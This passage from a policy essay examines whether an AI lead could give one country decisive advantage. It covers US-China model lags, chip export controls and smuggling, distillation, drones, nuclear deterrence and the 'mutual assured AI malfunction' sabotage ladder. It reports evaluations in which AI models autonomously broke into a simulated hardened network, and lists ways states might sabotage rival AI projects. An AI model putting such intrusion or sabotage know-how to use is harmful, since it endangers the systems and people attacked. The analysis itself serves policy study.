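Other forecasts are similarly cautious. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post on a recent article by Jones, agrees that AI can improve very rapidly and still add only modestly to growth in the medium term. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected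 substantial AI progress by 2030 but American growth of only 2.5% a year. The survey ended in February 2026, so the answers don't reflect what AI systems have done since.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to these weak links. People who expect explosive growth usually have in mind an AI that leaves no weak links. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) defines AGI as able to do every task a human can, including physical work through a robot, and argues that standard economic models predict it would have unprecedented effects almost immediately. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes if machines take over every task. But if 5% of tasks always require people and σ is 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95% raises output only about 3.6-fold.

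The size of an economic lead could depend on the last few tasks that machines cannot do. RAND leaves such tasks out of its main model by assuming that AGI can replace any worker. If such tasks remain, they would limit the leader's growth and give other countries something to sell it, such as skilled maintenance, permission to mine or a machine that only ASML can build.

A lead could still do harm even if growth were slow. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that an economy needs nearly all of its weak links automated before it grows much faster, but an attacker may need to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at software could help someone hack a financial system long before it made its owner's country much richer.

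## Whether rivals can be kept from catching up

Weak links would slow every country, but copying helps only the followers. Davidson, in his note for Forethought, treats copying as the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. A follower can start from a finished product instead of finding out by experiment what works, as the leader has to. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed.

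### Copying at human speed

Rivals can copy advances in AI without stealing anything. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, it published a graph showing how the model's scores rose with the computation used for each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Anyone who buys access to a model can also train another model on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it is built.

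To stop all this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales, making its own country poorer to hold others back even more. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, because its companies compete for foreign customers. He thinks the most likely exceptions are a small group seizing power, or the United States and its allies extending their chip controls to shut out authoritarian states.

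Daniel Kokotajlo replies that spies and engineers work at human speed. If an intelligence explosion let the leader make progress a hundred times as fast as people do now, a rival that needed a year to take apart a new product and build its own version would by then be a century of ordinary progress behind. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems in a data centre would hold the secrets, leaving no employees to bribe.

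Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, and that copying from clues should speed up at least as much as inventing from scratch. It turned out that the two had been imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo meant a world in which one country has superintelligence and the others have only people or much weaker AI. A simple formula shows why this matters. If a copy takes D years at human speed, the leader's AI speeds up research g-fold and the follower's AI speeds up copying f-fold, then by the time the follower finishes, the leader has moved on by

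D × g / f

years of ordinary progress. With D at 1 and g at 100, that is a century if the follower has no useful AI, but only two years if f is 50.

Kokotajlo guesses that at the height of an explosion, a project six months behind the leader might do research about a hundred times more slowly. Davidson accepts that such a follower could well be too slow. But he expects the burst of software progress to run out eventually, and followers to then have AI nearly as good as the leader's while most of the world's robot factories are still unbuilt. Kokotajlo expects the leader to be far ahead in factories by then.

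A leading country with perfect security might still lose part of its advantage by selling AI abroad. Most of the workers and machines that could put such AI to use are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI to direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots there. Germany could tax the factories, and its engineers could study them. If the US government banned the sales, American companies would lose revenue and might lose the customers to Chinese competitors.

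Kokotajlo agrees that many of the factories would be abroad but doubts that they would help their host countries much. European colonisers built railways, mines and plantations in Africa and India, often through peaceful trade, and the profits and power went mostly to Europe. Germany is in a better position than a colony because its government can tax, inspect and, if necessary, seize what is on its territory. These powers would be less useful if the robots obeyed only their American owners.

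The US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models overnight in June 2026 but relented on one of them within three weeks, so it has not yet shown that it would keep customers cut off for long.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Today's contest can show how well a leader keeps its advantage under more ordinary conditions, but it can't settle the argument between Davidson and Kokotajlo, because nobody has superintelligence yet. Estimates from 2026 put Chinese models between two and eight months behind the American frontier, and the lowest and highest estimates are for the same model.

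CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading models. DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list in advance and included two tests whose questions are not public. On a mathematics competition that both developers could prepare for, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

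CAISI combines the results of its tests by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. By this estimate, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times DeepSeek's.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) instead measures the lag from the date a proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score on a public index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a month had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag is therefore smallest when measured on release day. A Mozilla report puts the lag at four months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

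Chinese models tend to be further behind at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares them on an index of hacking tasks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
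| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | The same model, on CAISI's benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Mozilla, 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a general index | 2 to 3 months |

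A lag measured in months can also understate how differently two models perform in practice. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. In a separate test on flaws in the Chrome browser, the American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

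Chinese state media and some investors prefer percentages, which make the gap look smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was reporting about 3%. These percentages are hard to interpret because two models near full marks on a test will have similar scores even if one is much more capable. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to judge every generation of models by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is a product of its era.

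All of these estimates compare models that the public can use. American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes, so the true lead could be longer.

### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) multiplied the number of AI chips that Nvidia and Huawei were likely to make by the performance each had announced. He estimated that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures assume that Huawei is very successful and makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his middle case, Huawei makes half as many chips and produces about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027.

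McGuire's percentages compare two companies rather than two countries, so they leave out other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon and Hygon, and the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. They also leave out the American chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design. The percentages cover a year's production, not all the chips already in use.

Somala and Bye (2026) reached much the same result nine months later in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and Somala and Bye expect it to remain about four years behind until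 2030.

Huawei's main bottleneck in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory rather than processors. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, has more than enough capacity to make the processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory. Huawei produces more than that by also using stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes.

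American export policy has a large effect on the gap in AI computing power between the United States and China. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. If the United States sold China the B30A, a less powerful version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. Trump declined to allow those sales.

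Chinese models are only months behind American ones, which is surprising because Huawei makes a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a laboratory with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute should need about three years to reach the leader's current level. The lag is shorter partly because Chinese laboratories don't depend on Huawei alone, and because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers instead of training models. But a lag this short would be hard to explain if Chinese laboratories were learning nothing from American ones.

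Compute doesn't explain everything on the American side either. Amazon can buy as many chips as it likes, but by Raschka's measure its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi.

### How export controls work and where they leak

Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales to China of AI chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. It also bars foreign chipmakers such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, and since December 2024 it has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The United States and its allies block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, so SMIC makes Huawei's chips with a process that Nvidia last used for the A100. Somala and Bye think Chinese substitutes for these machines are unlikely to be ready before 2030.

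Smugglers have evaded the chip ban on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought into China chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000 H100s, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. It is also nearly as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026, if the 1.5 million chips it makes that year average half an H100 each.

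Some servers may be smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

The controls on manufacturing have also been evaded. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. These dies may have gone into many of the chips that Huawei later presented as evidence of Chinese progress.

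The US government has also deliberately allowed some chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which has six times the processing power of the best Nvidia chip China could previously buy. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. A House committee said in November 2026 that the government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by CFR. If those were all H200s, they would exceed Huawei's total output for the year.

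However, approved sales may not lead to deliveries. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in May that Beijing had kept out first the weaker H20 and then the H200.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent American chips legally, as long as somebody else owned them. A rule that took effect on 19 November tries to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains how it works:

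- **Rented computing power:** Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one.
- **Existing customers:** Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
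- **Countries on smuggling routes:** Exporters now need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though the rule exempts many sales to American-owned companies there.
- **Chip factories:** Manufacturers have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer is not meant for AI.

A Chinese company might still rent small amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. That would help it serve customers but would be a poor way to train a frontier model, which requires tens of thousands of chips working closely together. Enforcement is the larger uncertainty. In 2024, American agencies began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys many Nvidia chips. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes divisions within the Trump administration over foreign chip sales, so it is hard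 to predict how freely officials will grant licences.

The same rule formally abolished a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing, including a control on exporting the weights of some AI models. Washington now relies even more on controlling hardware.

Brookings argues that extending controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies from the world market. That warning would be more pressing if buyers in Malaysia or Brazil had another supplier. Huawei can't yet meet demand in China, and in December 2025 McGuire found no large Chinese-owned cluster of AI chips outside the country. If Chinese production grows as planned, extending controls would cost American companies more.

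### Distillation

Export controls do not stop a Chinese laboratory from distilling an American model, which means sending it many tasks and training another model on the answers. Distillation takes far less compute than discovering good answers by trial and error, and it does not require access to the stronger model's weights.

Anthropic wants Washington to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models, as part of its plan to extend the American lead. The effect would depend on how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which is hard for outsiders to tell.

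Public test results suggest that distillation is only part of the explanation. Chinese models built mostly on copied answers should rarely beat the American models they copied, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a world ranking for coding agents in the summer of 2026, according to Bloomberg Intelligence. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks, and copying answers doesn't explain the lower cost. However, Chinese models do unusually well on well-known benchmarks compared with private ones. This is consistent with learning from other models' answers to similar questions, but it could also come from ordinary practice on those benchmarks.

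A successful crackdown would provide better evidence. If American companies blocked most distillation and the lag then grew from four months to ten, distillation would probably have been responsible for much of the catch-up. But laboratories would still learn from published research and by working out how other companies trained their models, as DeepSeek did in 2025 when it built R1 using improved versions of American training techniques.

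### Whether controls speed up China's chip industry

Critics say the controls push China to build the industry they were meant to hold back. Chinese chips have gained share in their home market. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that domestic chips held more than half of that market. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of the year. In April DeepSeek announced that it was moving to Huawei's chips. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, finds that the rollout of Chinese chips "seemingly accelerated" as the controls tightened.

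Market share is a poor measure of what the controls have done for Chinese chipmakers, though. Suppose China buys 60 foreign chips and 40 domestic ones. If controls halve its imports, the domestic share rises from 40% to 57% even though Chinese firms sell no more chips than before, and China has 30 fewer chips in total.

The controls also have opposing effects on Huawei. Banning sales of finished chips gives it customers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and their money and engineering help it improve. Banning sales of chipmaking machines and memory limits how many chips it can make. Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so extra memory would help it more than extra customers do. Beijing has also created some of this demand by keeping out Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell.

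So far the limits on supply have mattered more. The controls have probably helped Huawei find customers and encouraged Chinese developers to write software for its chips, but Huawei has not gained on Nvidia in computing power. McGuire forecasts that it will fall further behind, while Somala and Bye forecast that it will stay about four years behind.

The critics may be right about the 2030s. Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease by 2030, and if Chinese companies also learn to make advanced lithography machines, the United States will have lost both the Chinese market and its leverage over China. The controls therefore make more sense if one expects AI to transform the balance of power within a few years rather than over decades.

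### Months in models, years in chips

After four years of export controls, the United States is about four years ahead in chips but less than a year ahead in publicly available models, by every estimate above. A lead in chips lasts because, to catch up, rivals would need machines that only ASML makes and years of practice using them. Model developers reveal some of what puts them ahead whenever they publish a result or sell access to their models.

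The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic aims for would therefore be new in this contest. Tighter controls might achieve it, but the November rule is too recent to know its effect. The lead might also grow if AI automated AI research, because the country with more chips could then run more AI researchers. RAND's simulations suggest that after such automation it would be too late to start denying a rival chips, which is an argument for closing the leaks beforehand.

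A month's lead also represents more progress when the pace is faster. If the pace doubles, a four-month lag represents as much progress as an eight-month lag did before. UK AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, but that drop may therefore overstate how much ground Chinese developers have gained.

American laboratories could also protect their lead by keeping their best models to themselves, since rivals can't distil a model they can't use. But the laboratories would then lose some of the revenue that helps pay for the chips they need to stay ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $105 billion a year, roughly ten times the AI revenue of six leading Chinese companies, according to Stewart.

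## Whether a lead brings military dominance, and whether rivals would allow it

A country that stayed ahead in AI would still have to turn its lead into military power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two degrees of success. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most contests, but those with nuclear weapons could still destroy its cities. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have removed that threat too, leaving every other country at its mercy. Huge numbers of autonomous weapons, or much better hacking, might bring subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly, which is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, would require new weapons that could defeat nuclear retaliation.

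### Mass production of autonomous weapons

Weapons without crews can be small, cheap and disposable, so factories can make far more of them. Earlier drones each needed a human controller, which limited how many an army could use at once, and enemies could jam their radio links. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) argues that AI solves both problems. Cheap chips let a drone find its target without a pilot, and a central system can coordinate hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, which no human staff could do. Ferguson also thinks only AI could react fast enough to stop an attack by 10,000 such drones.

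Most of Ferguson's evidence comes from Ukraine, which expects to make ten million drones in 2026, or about 27,000 a day. Drones now cause 70 to 80% of Russian casualties, and in May they hit 180,000 targets. If Ukraine spread its production evenly over the year, it made fewer than five drones that month for every target hit. Many of these figures come from Ukrainian commanders, who have reason to inflate them. Ferguson describes a strip about 20 miles wide along the front where soldiers often survive for only minutes, and says that Russia can no longer advance despite its much larger population and economy.

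The United States is far behind in drone production. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to raise production to 300,000 drones by 2027, a number Ukraine would make in 11 days at its expected rate. Ferguson expects China to make 8 to 15 million in 2026, but he cites a page of statistics about DJI, which mainly makes civilian drones, so the figure is weak evidence of China's weapons production. China's industrial base would still let it expand drone production quickly in a war.

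Ferguson, who invests in AI companies, concludes that AI favours large powers over small ones, and calls the opposite view "a dangerous illusion". But in both wars he discusses, the smaller country did better than expected. Ukraine stopped Russia, and Ferguson himself thinks the United States lost a war with Iran that it should have won. He blames obsolete forces and rigid institutions, and thinks tens of thousands of coordinated American drones a day would have changed the result. He may be right, but no large power has yet used a modern drone force against a capable opponent. So far drones have helped armies hold ground more than take it.

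A lead in AI models would not be enough to build a drone force, which Ferguson says also requires factories, data from real battles, and a government able to overcome resistance from its own armed forces and arms makers. China has the factories but has not fought a war since 1979. The United States has the models and plenty of experience of war, but no competitive drone industry. Many smaller states can get drone designs, explosives, chips and open-source AI models, so Ferguson expects them to acquire serious drone forces too. Trump and Xi reached an understanding in November that people should be involved in launching major operations, but it would do little to slow any of this.

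### Cyber operations

Hacking played only a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though many experts had expected it to be decisive. CNAS (2025) explains that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to have one ready when an army needs it. AI that did the work in hours would remove this bottleneck, and a country with enough compute could attack many networks at once.

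A test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that AI is already removing it. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Until April, no model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended network. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI's chief executive had expected the new network to hold out for much longer.

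The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other ways the test was easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards and some standard protections were off, the network was small, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

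The test had no active defenders, so it shows only that a model can find a way through a well-built network. It doesn't show whether the model could hide from people looking for it, get back in after being removed, or keep its access for months until a war began. An attack that takes 15 hours when nobody responds might take weeks or fail against active defenders.

Evidence from the 2026 war with Iran is mixed. The International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's *Operational Integration of AI and Cyber* describes AI and hacking as core parts of the American and Israeli campaign, with AI helping to develop targets. But the Modern War Institute at West Point found that Iran's own hacking had limited strategic effect, partly because Iran wanted to avoid escalation. This fits the view in *Is Cyber Revolutionary or Barely Relevant in Modern Warfare?* (Healey, 2025) that hacking has long had the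 potential to transform war but has not yet done so.

Criminals and spies have been quicker to benefit. In September 2026 an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI favoured attackers, because defenders could not yet use it as freely. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) noted that there had not yet been a rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches. Two months later, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that the rise had begun, although the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* agrees that attackers will gain in the short term, but expects defenders to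 have the advantage in the long run.

A state that wanted to dominate others through hacking would probably have to strike within months of a breakthrough. In July, open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best models at hacking, and defenders can use the best models to repair flaws before rivals find them. Even if the state struck in time, a nuclear-armed victim could still retaliate.

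### What AI would have to do to defeat nuclear retaliation

Nuclear powers protect their ability to strike back, or second-strike capability, by making their weapons hard to find or destroy. The United States has missiles in silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also drive missiles around on trucks. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to take this capability away:

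- **Destroy the weapons first.** The attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, and hit them and the silos at almost the same moment.
- **Stop the order to retaliate.** The attacker would have to disable the networks that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders.
- **Intercept the missiles.** The attacker would have to shoot down nearly everything that survived.

AI could help to find submarines by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar. But radar barely penetrates seawater, the search would cover tens of millions of square miles, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous. AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because it is good at picking out objects in large collections of images. The defender can respond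 cheaply, though, with netting over roads, decoy trucks and faster driving.

Missile defence would have to track hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from decoys, and hit them all in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's. Even perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a city.

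Hacking might delay an order to retaliate, but nuclear states use several separate networks, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarine commanders also carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told them to retaliate if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country.

A disarming strike is so difficult because it has to be almost perfect. If a country has n weapons and the attacker has a chance p of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is pⁿ. For a country with 300 weapons, this gives:

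| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | almost zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

If the attacker could destroy 99% of the weapons and intercept 90% of the rest, its chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 5% to 74%. In reality, failures would tend to happen together, because a decoy that fooled the attacker's AI once would probably fool it many times. That could make a perfect strike more likely than the table suggests. It would also make massive retaliation more likely if something went wrong, and the attacker could never rehearse the strike to find out whether it would work.

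### The dispute over whether AI will end nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end deterrence (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). He thinks a disarming strike is too complex to rely on without a real test, and the defender has too many ways to foil it. Even a state with far more wealth and conventional weapons could not safely invade a nuclear power. He worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

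In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that deterrence has survived mainly because defeating it would cost too much. He argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford fleets of radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That might make the state's leaders less reluctant to order one.

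Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A tenfold reduction in the interceptor's cost would only bring it level with the missile's. He then imagines a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold reduction.

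Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which suggest a smaller saving. Research and administration make up 49% to 69% of the companies' spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall two- or threefold. He expects parts to get cheaper too, because much of their price covers engineering and testing. A sensor that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Larger savings are possible, but he also assumes that the defender's costs stay the same. A rival whose AI was only months behind could also build its missiles and decoys more cheaply.

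The outcome also depends on timing. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that dangerous "windows of vulnerability" could open if AI gave one state an advantage faster than its rivals could adapt. Satellites, underwater sensors and interceptors would take years to build, and other governments would have advance warning. The United States plans to launch the first of its new radar satellites in 2028. A lead of 12 to 24 months might well run out before a full network was ready, unless an industrial explosion made construction much faster.

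Better software could give rivals less warning. If a new AI system located China's mobile launchers using data that American satellites already collected, Beijing might not find out. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy similarly became better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

Some strategists think a first strike would not have to be perfect. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage an enemy could do, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Most academics who study deterrence reply that no goal would be worth even a few nuclear explosions at home. If AI let an attacker destroy 99% of a rival's 300 weapons instead of 90%, three would survive instead of 30. A president who expected such light retaliation might still not dare to attack, but could make more convincing threats. In *Artificial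 Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threats to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because they risked Armageddon.

Under Pimpale's definition in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state would have to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The United States, for example, would have to disarm Russia as well as China.

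Wealth gives a state limited power over a rival that can retaliate. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have economies about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have little power to make it do anything it strongly opposes. Their share of the three countries' combined output is about 99.9%, more than the 99% of world output that Davidson thinks would bring a decisive strategic advantage. The comparison is imperfect because, besides nuclear weapons, North Korea has China's support and artillery within range of Seoul. But it suggests that outgrowing a nuclear power would not be enough to control it.

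### The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear monopoly, which ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, did not stop Soviet-backed communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia or prevent the Berlin blockade a few months later. The Soviet Union hurried to build its own bomb, with help from spies, rather than submit.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not want to start another war and thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, did propose preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But the United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and destroying some Soviet cities would not have let it govern the rest of the country.

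The atomic bomb was a decisive weapon, but it did not give the United States control of the world. This precedent is less reassuring about superintelligence, which might provide the soldiers, police and administrators a conqueror needs, as well as the weapons. A more ruthless government might also have used the bomb to demand far more than the United States did.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

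In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would not wait to see how a leader used its advantage. They think any power that tried to dominate the world through AI should expect others to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation could deter it. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

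A rival would have reason to act whether or not the leader could control its AI. If the leader kept control, the rival would be at its mercy, and if the leader lost control, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly drastic responses:

1. **Espionage:** reading developers' messages and spying on their devices and offices.
2. **Covert sabotage:** stealing models, corrupting training runs or making chips fail more often.
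3. **Open cyberattack:** deleting code, or disabling data centres and the power plants that supply them.
4. **Physical attack:** striking data centres or power plants with weapons.
5. **Wider hostilities:** attacking many data centres, or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" uses Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, as its model for covert sabotage. The paper argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the AI powers, and that a standoff could delay superintelligence long enough for governments to agree on ways to verify each other's projects.

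However, MAIM requires more of governments than MAD did, because a state has to attack first, based on its judgement of what a rival's computers are doing and will soon be able to do. Under MAD, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else.

### Whether rivals could recognise a bid for dominance in time

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on AI projects is easy. They say a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or an iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. AISI's latest results make this claim more plausible. But a spy who reads a laboratory's messages may still not learn whether its next model will be a breakthrough, because the researchers themselves may disagree.

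RAND's crisis exercises suggest that officials would find this hard to judge too. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which players advised the American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then that an American company claimed to have reached it. The players had to decide whether such claims were true, and wanted the government to develop the ability to assess them quickly. Beijing would know even less than Washington about an American company's work.

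Rivals might also have very little time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possibility of automated research moving ten times as fast as today's. At that speed, if a government took six months to gather evidence, decide and prepare an attack, the project it was targeting would make five years' worth of progress in the meantime.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states would be able to demand inspections by threatening sabotage, so they would not have to depend on spies alone. AI inspectors could examine a data centre's code and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing its secrets. They admit this is speculative. Charles Ferguson thinks reliable verification is nearly impossible, because developers can hide or falsify software and data.

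### Whether sabotage would work without starting a war

Data centres are easy to damage, as Iran's drone strikes in the Gulf showed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that no current defence can protect an above-ground site from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building underground instead would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

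Stopping an AI project for good is harder. Pimpale argues that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a leader that is far enough ahead will already have trained very capable AIs. Copies of a model can survive the destruction of the building where it was trained, and the leader could use that model to strengthen its defences. But rivals would find it hardest to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial research early on, when sabotage would work best.

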